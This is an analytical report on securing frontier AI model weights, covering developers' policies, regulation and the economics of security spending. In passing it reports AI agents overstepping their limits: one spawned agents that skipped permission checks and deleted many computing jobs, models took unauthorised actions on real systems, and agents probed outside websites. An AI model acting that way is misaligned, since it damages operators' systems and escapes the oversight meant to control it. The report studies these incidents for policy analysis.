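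Even a good estimate is useless if nobody acts on it. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. Managers asked for more research and didn't build higher defences. In March 2011 a tsunami of roughly that size flooded the plant and most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

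Some evidence suggests that safety cases and incident reports help. Since the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, no fire or explosion on a British oil platform has killed nearly as many people, and commercial flying has become far safer since the 1970s. Better equipment and training also contributed, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases and incident reports. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters, so paperwork that failed gets far more attention than an analysis that led someone to replace a valve.

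In the Nimrod, JPMorgan and Fukushima cases, risk documents existed, but people with authority didn't let them affect decisions. An AI developer's board can check for this problem by asking which safeguards the company bought, or which launches it delayed, because of the risk register. If there have been none for several years, the register is probably a formality. The developer can also let auditors visit the site without notice and compare the safety case with the actual locks, alarms and network connections. If the auditors find serious faults, they should have the power to delay a model until staff have fixed them.

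## What developers have done and what governments require

Almost everything frontier developers have published about security deals with networks, accounts and software. Their policies also mix commitments with goals. A commitment is something a company says it will do in any case, a goal is something it aims to achieve by a certain date, and completed work is a safeguard it says is already in use. These distinctions matter for physical security because a company can announce a goal for its buildings years before construction starts.

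### Five developers' policies

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's related documents with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures disclosed | Who checks |
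|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | A goal for data centre security, due July 2027 | Its own executives, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | No stated level | Fingerprint scans and tighter data centre security, according to a press report | An internal safety group advises and company leaders decide |
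| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | SL2 for most abilities, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Google's general data centre security | Internal review |
| Meta | "High" or "critical" risk from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons | None named | Access for a small team only | Internal review |
| xAI | No trigger, one standard throughout | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | None | Internal staff responsible for each risk |

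The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started scanning fingerprints at the doors of certain rooms and had increased security at its data centres, partly out of fear that Chinese competitors would copy its work. Google has long publicised the fences, cameras and biometric checks at its data centres, but it describes them as general practice and doesn't promise to add more when a model becomes more dangerous.

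Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to hold the company to, because anyone can look up what RAND recommends at SL3. But the company presents the levels as recommendations, and it reserves SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta's policy is the hardest to test because it doesn't name the attacker it is meant to stop, so an auditor can't tell whether a safeguard such as a locked door is enough.

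### What version 3 changed about protection against states

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It used if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 and described its security measures at the time as protection against non-state attackers. The measures included limits on data leaving its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access.

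The next level, ASL-4, was supposed to protect against state attackers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's SL4. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to meet the ASL-4 standard before its models passed certain thresholds, and to pause if it couldn't.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed both promises. Anthropic still commits to maintain ASL-3. Protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now only a recommendation to the whole industry, and it applies at two thresholds:

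- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.
- A model could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress.

At the second threshold, Anthropic also recommends safeguards that would stop any insider, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. The recommendation doesn't require companies to protect their weights from each other if a credible safety regime binds them all.

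Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, and two of them bear on security. In the policy, Anthropic argued that a company that stopped to build better defences could fall behind less careful competitors, which might leave the world less safe. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) argued that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

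The second reason doesn't quite fit, because RAND was talking about SL5, and the standard Anthropic stopped promising to meet was SL4, which is less demanding. The first reason is stronger, but it justifies dropping a promise to pause better than dropping a promise about buildings. A company loses its lead if it pauses, whereas ordering a better building two years in advance mainly costs it money, although isolated networks would also slow down its researchers.

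Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably. They thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise nobody expects the company to honour, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

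Anthropic could restore some protection against states in two situations. If it has a model past the second threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge this.

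### Anthropic's goals for physical security

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The roadmap's archive, *Previous goals*, shows what happened to a plan to test extreme security.

In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a small-scale "mock secure research environment" to find out how its staff would work on isolated networks with matching physical controls, and how much productivity they would lose. In April it chose this as one of two ambitious security projects and set a deadline of 15 May for listing the necessary components and estimating costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that the staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

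In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substantive parts of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It had started introducing those controls and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The archive lists the project as completed, so a reader who checked only its status would think the physical security work had been done.

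This was probably a reasonable use of the staff's time, because researchers can learn how irritating an isolated network is without posting guards. But a test without searches, escorts or a phone ban will underestimate how much the full set of safeguards would slow people down.

The other project, which has less to do with buildings, is a prototype Anthropic built to check whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that someone, including an intruder, had secretly replaced or altered a model, but it wouldn't prevent theft.

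On 19 October Anthropic added data centre physical security to its roadmap. It explained that physical security matters more as it builds its own data centres and rents whole machines without a cloud provider's software on them. The new item is one of a list of security improvements, and Anthropic's goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027, so it could meet that goal without finishing the physical work.

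The date may also be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is close to the threshold at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. If both forecasts are right, the most valuable models will arrive months before the physical improvements are due. A new building ordered in October 2026 would take even longer.

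### Controls in use and who reviews them

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The newest one came out in August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it lists ten controls that protect the weights:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of the only programs that may run
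- physical keys for logging in
- approval of individual devices
- restrictions on where staff can store weights in the cloud
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts
- separation between networks
- central monitoring for unusual behaviour
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

None of these controls is a wall, a guard or a search at the door. Anthropic's weights may still be in guarded buildings, since cloud companies guard their own sites and Anthropic may not want to describe its own arrangements, but outsiders have no basis for judging the physical security. Anthropic also withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls and didn't say which six.

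The report describes incidents in which controls failed or didn't apply. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. In another case, nobody was logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic learned of the problem.

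In the second case, Anthropic had monitoring, but it didn't cover that employee or those agents. A developer could make the same mistake with a building by putting cameras on the front door but not the loading dock. Gaps like these are a good reason for outsiders to check.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

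Voluntary reviews do happen. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of the February 2026 report using some information that Anthropic hadn't published. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer with private access will criticise the company. But METR reviewed the danger of automated research, not the security of the weights.

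Even a compulsory review might do little to improve the security of buildings. The policy requires reviewers to have significant expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not in physical security. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers procedure and not results. A developer that wanted to test the security of its buildings properly would have to hire different people, such as a team that attempts a break-in.

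### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was available from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Machines in other companies' data centres therefore have to process the model's weights. Critics have argued that this meant Anthropic did not meet its own ASL-3 standard.

The argument depends on who counts as an insider. In May 2025, shortly before it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the standard must protect against. The company defines these as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. One critic pointed out that data centre executives at the cloud companies clearly have access to such systems.

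An Anthropic employee replied that thousands of people at partner companies probably did not have authorised access to the weights. The critic answered that hardly anyone at a partner company has authorised access, but that this was irrelevant because the definition refers to the machines. The employee had the impression that Anthropic's protections were broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard, even for partners' staff who could physically reach the machines, but said that the decision was not theirs and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They also said that Anthropic might still treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the standard's scope.

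Either reading of the definition is awkward for Anthropic. If cloud staff who can reach the machines are sophisticated insiders, the standard doesn't cover them, and Anthropic hasn't broken it. But then the exception is much larger than Anthropic suggested when it introduced it, partly because only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model. If cloud staff aren't sophisticated insiders, the standard does cover them, and Anthropic has to show that its controls would stop a technician, or a manager who orders a technician to help.

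The risk of an attempted theft grows with the number of people who can reach the machines. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting one. The chance that at least one person tries is about 2% with 20 people and about 86% with 2,000. Most attempts would probably fail, because the weights are encrypted on the drives and a technician can't simply read them off a chip. The safety of the weights would then depend on the hardware and on the cloud company's supervision of its staff, rather than on Anthropic limiting access to a few trusted people.

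Anthropic's other reason for the exception is also open to question. It argued that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people having unrestricted access to a model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) This is probably true of most thefts, since a spy would want to keep the weights to himself. But a thief who published the weights would give everyone permanent access, while a developer can usually fix a jailbreak.

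The critics have the better argument about the definition, because its wording concerns systems, not authorisation. But they haven't shown that cloud staff could steal the weights. Whether they could depends on controls that neither Anthropic nor its partners have published. An independent inspection of a few of the cloud data centres would settle this better than further argument about the policy's wording.

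### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's recent actions show how one developer responded when it thought a model might be unusually dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

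These steps were costly and, unlike most of what developers publish about security, they are completed actions. But the pauses, which covered training, access and the use of tools, were meant to stop the model from attacking other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents had done to the AI company Hugging Face in July, and they did little to keep spies out of data centres.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals with incidents in which its models, tested without their usual cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. In three of them, an outside company's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access.

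OpenAI restricted Astra after discovering that it could break into well-defended networks, and it makes sense for developers to deal first with a problem they can see. But the same ability makes the model worth more to a foreign intelligence service, so it was also a reason to guard the weights more closely. Anthropic's August report, as the blogger summarises it, recognises that stricter checks on customers and defences against copying a model through its answers make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

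### What level developers have reached

Nobody has published a measurement of any developer's security level. The available estimates come from the companies themselves or from outsiders with limited access.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | No developer could yet reach SL5 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | A fictional leading developer is at SL2 and working towards SL3 |
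| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Attackers could steal models from today's leading data centres |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | No frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers |

These estimates are compatible, and together they suggest that the leading developers are around SL2 or SL3. Anthropic's statement is the most convincing, because the company had no commercial reason to make such an admission. The statement is less reliable about competitors, whose defences Anthropic can't inspect. The Gladstone claim is the hardest to check.

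A company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. Both cover criminal groups and corporate spies, but SL3 also covers insiders, including those with access to the machines, whom ASL-3 excludes.

The levels also combine many different safeguards, and a company may be much better at some than at others. Anthropic's list of controls looks strong on logins and network access, where a software company already has experience. It provides no evidence about perimeters, radio shielding or searches. IAPS noted in its study of 21 experts that there was no standard for AI data centres. This may help explain the difference, because developers had nothing to measure a building against. The draft SL5 Standard begins to fill this gap, but it has no independent inspector. Until one exists, any claim that a site has reached SL3 or SL4 is mostly the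 owner's opinion.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn parts of these voluntary policies into law. The laws differ in how much they cover physical security and in whether they require developers to report a theft.

| Measure | Security duty | Reporting a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Within five days, under the Code |
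| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | Within 15 days, if someone dies or is injured as a result |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar published framework | Within 72 hours, if the incident meets the law's definition |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Physical and cybersecurity requirements for the military's AI suppliers | Depends on the contract |
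| British designation of data centres as critical infrastructure | None by itself | None by itself |

The European rules are the most specific. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must protect the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Under the code, the developer has to write down which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects. This is a simple form of the nuclear industry's design basis threat, except that the developer writes it.

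The Code also lists safeguards. A developer should limit entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to staff who need it, and should inspect those sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. It should keep a register of every place where the weights are stored and check the backgrounds of people with access. The list also includes confidential computing, which researchers defeated with cheap interposers a few months after the Code came out, so it is not a substitute for limiting entry and inspecting sites.

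A developer that doesn't sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must still comply with the AI Act, and has to show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and test models, but it has no corps of inspectors to visit data centres in the way that nuclear inspectors visit power plants. The Code exempts a model from its security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief could simply download the better model.

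Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could probably comply by accurately describing modest protections. The developer is also allowed to leave out details that would endanger its security.

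California's reporting rule has a large gap. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights and took them home, and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. A report made after someone was hurt would be much less useful. The European Code would require the developer to report the same theft within five days of learning about it. California's largest penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year would be $600 million.

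After amendments, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. The main differences for security are its shorter reporting deadline and a new state office to oversee developers. Like SB 53, the act gives developers a legal reason to keep promises about securing their buildings but doesn't require them to make any.

The US defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, is potentially stricter because the government is the customer. It directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to include it in its contracts. The framework must cover physical security and cybersecurity, as well as dishonest staff, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft, and it must set stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks. A developer can avoid these duties by not selling to the military. But a company that builds a hardened site for the military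 may find it convenient to keep other valuable models there, so the rules could improve security more widely.

In September 2024 Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation imposed no duties, but operators can expect advice from the security agencies and government support in an emergency, which may be useful against drones or a power grid failure. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed obligations, such as managing security risks and reporting serious incidents. It would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any frontier training site would easily exceed both limits, but the bill is mainly about keeping services running, so an operator could comply with much of it and still have its model weights stolen.

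## How much to spend

A developer should keep adding safeguards as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion. Safeguards usually become worse value as a company buys more of them. The first million dollars might pay for locks that stop most opportunists, while the hundredth million might barely inconvenience a spy. (The British duty to reduce risk, described earlier, demands more than this.)

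### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this rule into a formula. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, and *L* the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* more dollars lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*, for a net gain of (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*. The gain is largest when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by one dollar.

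The answer depends on how quickly *S* falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for this, in which α and β measure how well spending works:

- *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup>
- *S* = *v*<sup>α*z* + 1</sup>

In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It is often much lower. In the simplest case of the first family, where β is 1, it never exceeds 25%.

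In the second family, if information is extremely vulnerable, the best choice may be to spend nothing on protecting it, because a realistic budget would hardly reduce the risk. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its businesses that so many people know about that it is nearly public. Some training know-how may be similarly hard to protect because researchers carry it in their heads, whereas weights are easier to secure.

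The model has several assumptions that matter for AI:

- The company makes one decision about one kind of attack.
- Security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but doesn't affect whether anyone tries.
- Even the first dollar helps, and there are no fixed costs.
- The company cares only about the average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion like a certain loss of $100 million.
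- The loss isn't catastrophic.

The assumption about fixed costs does not hold for secure buildings. Suppose a hardened building costs $600 million, nothing cheaper works, and the building would cut the expected loss from $1,000 million to $100 million. The company should buy it, even though it costs 60% of the expected loss. The last assumption is an even bigger problem, and Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets".

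The business school where the model was developed still presents 37% as a practical benchmark for executives and recommends updating the inputs as threats change (Maryland Smith, 2026). A frontier developer shouldn't treat 37% as a limit, although this may be good advice for a retailer protecting a customer list.

### An example with and without harm to outsiders

Suppose that an AI company expects to lose $1,000 million from theft if it spends nothing on security, and that spending *z* million dollars divides this loss by (1 + 0.01*z*). These figures are invented. Spending $100 million would halve the loss, and spending $900 million would cut it to a tenth.

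The next dollar of spending prevents 10 / (1 + 0.01*z*)<sup>2</sup> dollars of loss. This equals one dollar when 1 + 0.01*z* is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, so the company should spend about $216 million. Its expected loss would still be about $316 million, but reducing this further would cost more than it saved.

Now suppose a theft would also harm people outside the company, for example because a terrorist might use the model, and the total expected loss is $10,000 million. By the same calculation, the best level of spending is then $900 million. The table shows both calculations, with losses and spending in millions of dollars.

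| Spending | Company's remaining loss | Next dollar saves the company | Everyone's remaining loss | Next dollar saves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10.00 | 10,000 | $100.00 |
| 100 | 500 | $2.50 | 5,000 | $25.00 |
| 216 | 316 | $1.00 | 3,160 | $10.00 |
| 900 | 100 | $0.10 | 1,000 | $1.00 |

Raising its spending from $216 million to $900 million would cost the company another $684 million and prevent about $2,160 million of harm. But the company itself would have borne only $216 million of that harm, so it would be $468 million worse off. At $900 million, its spending and remaining loss total $1,000 million, the same as it would have lost with no security at all. A company that cares only about its own losses therefore has no reason to spend that much.

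Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality. This harm also makes rules based on percentages hard to use. The company's best spending is 22% of its own expected loss, while the best spending for everyone is four times as much money but only 9% of the total loss.

### Why a developer may lose less than everyone else

Gekker and colleagues point out that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a theft could endanger the developer's business. However, the developer still has the original after a thief copies it. If a foreign intelligence service keeps its copy secret, the developer's customers will probably keep paying, and the company may lose far less than it spent on training.

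The commercial value of any one model also falls quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability and export controls, reproducing a 2023 model in 2026 would cost less than $10 million, even if the original training had cost several times as much. The harm a stolen model could do to outsiders may not fall as fast, since a thief may need only a few months to use it in an attack.

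Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't produce enough security. The first is that developers don't bear all the harm that poor security causes. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden weakness in an American model to use in a war, and this would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first.

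Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of preparing for AI emergencies are spread across society, but the costs fall on the companies that slow down or pay for spare capacity. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much warming would cause it. Developers have a similar problem, since nobody knows which model will be the first that is truly dangerous to lose.

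Customers, however, can push developers to spend more on security. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will demand more safety and security than consumers do. But it warns that outsiders may find it hard to see how companies use their models internally. This is a serious gap because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly for developers whose models do AI research inside the company. Such a developer would have a strong motive to keep its models from competitors, but no customers would be asking whether the models were safe from spies.

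### Jones's estimate for existential risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much a country should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, a typical person divides their income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as safety spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

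u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life if they survive, and β discounts the future. As before, the person should keep spending until the benefit lost by consuming one dollar less equals the value of the extra chance of survival.

Jones assumed in his baseline a 1% risk of extinction, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He valued a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, and gave no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend was 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

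The answer is so high because a 1% chance of losing a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which is more than annual American GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He acknowledges there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

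| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

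Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. When Jones allowed the extinction risk to be up to 10%, instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview for Stanford, Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

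In 33% of the original runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. The best amount can drop abruptly, from 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove 20% of the risk to zero if it can remove only 10%.

The effectiveness of spending is therefore a crucial input, but there is hardly any evidence about it. In the simulations, Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The 8.1% is also an average of the best budgets for people who know all the inputs. Someone who has to choose one budget without knowing them might do better with a higher or lower figure. The paper makes a good case that a small risk of extinction can justify a very large budget, but its support for any particular amount is much weaker.

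It also covers every way of reducing the risk, including alignment research and model testing, and doesn't say how much should go to security. But the same method of valuing lives can be applied to a single danger. The earlier event tree for stolen weights gave an invented 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mass killing. If the attack killed a million people and each life were valued at $10 million, the damage would be $10 trillion and the expected loss $1 billion a year. An egress limit that cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 would be worth up to $900 million a year, nearly all of it to people outside the company. That value is as uncertain as the probabilities in the tree.

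### The call for a third of research budgets

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers made a simpler proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to the funding for making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

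The one-third share is a judgement about priorities. Unlike Jones's figure, it was not calculated with an economic model, so it has no inputs to vary. It is easier to check than a share of expected loss, because a company knows its research budget but can only guess its chance of being robbed.

The amount depends heavily on what counts as research. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $10 billion on computing for their experiments. A third of the spending on researchers is about $0.7 billion, while a third of the total is $4 billion. Guards and walls probably wouldn't count, since they aren't research. A company could therefore meet the target with a poorly protected building, or miss it despite spending billions on physical security. The proposal is mainly useful as a challenge to companies that spend almost nothing on safety research, and it gives little guidance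 on physical security.

### What the safeguards cost

*Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year. These plans cover more than AI, but data centres account for much of the money.

Little of the money goes on the building itself. The consultancy McKinsey expects about 15% of investment in AI infrastructure to pay for land, materials and site development, which would be $6 billion for a $40 billion site. Doubling the cost of the building would therefore add only about 15% to the total. SL5 would probably add no more than that, because the draft standard mostly requires sealed and shielded rooms and doesn't call for a bunker.

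Delaying a data centre's opening can cost more than employing guards. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. The table combines these figures with some from earlier sections to estimate roughly what each safeguard would cost at a one-gigawatt site.

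| Cost | Rough amount | Share of $40 billion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at ten posts | $7.3 million a year | 0.02% a year | The earlier estimate from nuclear rules |
| Vetting 1,000 people | $10 million | 0.03% | $10,000 each |
| Opening three months late | $1.25 billion | 3% | The Carnegie figure grows in proportion to size and time |
| Accelerators 10% slower | $4 billion | 10% | The slowdown that Gekker and colleagues would tolerate in a secure weight module |
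| A building that costs twice as much | $6 billion | 15% | The McKinsey share applies to this site |

These figures are illustrations, not builders' quotes. Nobody can give the price of an SL5 data centre because nobody has built one. Nevo says full-scale government SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars, but one large ordinary site costs roughly the same, so that estimate doesn't isolate the cost of security. The five developers' safety policies don't include prices for their safeguards either.

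Slower research may be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate. If isolated networks and searches made a $10 billion-a-year research programme 10% less productive, the loss would be equivalent to $1 billion a year, over 100 times the cost of the guards. Anthropic has run work on isolated networks to measure this loss, but without the matching physical controls.

Responding to an alarm is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. If a $40 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, each day of shutdown costs about $22 million. A manager deciding during an alarm whether to stop the machines will be tempted to assume that the alarm is false, so a developer should decide in advance which alarms justify a shutdown.

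Guards and vetting cost so little compared with the machines that they would be worthwhile even if they prevented very few thefts. Slower chips and isolated networks are much harder to justify. A developer might have good reason to use them for a model that could automate AI research, but not for an ordinary chatbot.

### Paying early for something that may go unused

Some safeguards are far cheaper if a developer plans them before construction. IAPS says building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends involving security staff before buying land, because compensating for a bad location can be prohibitively expensive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that building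 abroad can create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse.

By spending a small amount now, a developer gains the option to act quickly later. The SL5 Task Force aims to give developers this option. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without such preparation, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Suppose preparing a site with suitable walls, cable routes and space for shielded racks would cost $300 million. If a dangerous model then appeared, a prepared developer could finish the work in six months, while an unprepared one would need two and a half years. The unprepared developer would face an expected loss of $1 billion a year during the extra two years, so preparation would save $2 billion if it was needed and nothing otherwise. It is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 15%. If the expected loss to everyone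 is ten times the developer's own, counting that loss lowers the threshold to 1.5%.

The money could still be wasted if the most dangerous models end up at another site or a later version of the SL5 Standard requires different walls. Preparing a building makes more sense than buying secure chips years ahead, because accelerators lose value quickly as better ones appear, while a building can protect several generations of models. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so later models may be worth much more to a thief than the first.

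Nevo's plan reduces possible waste by proceeding in stages. The government would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models, and only then build full-scale facilities. The pilot sites could also hold, in an emergency, a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

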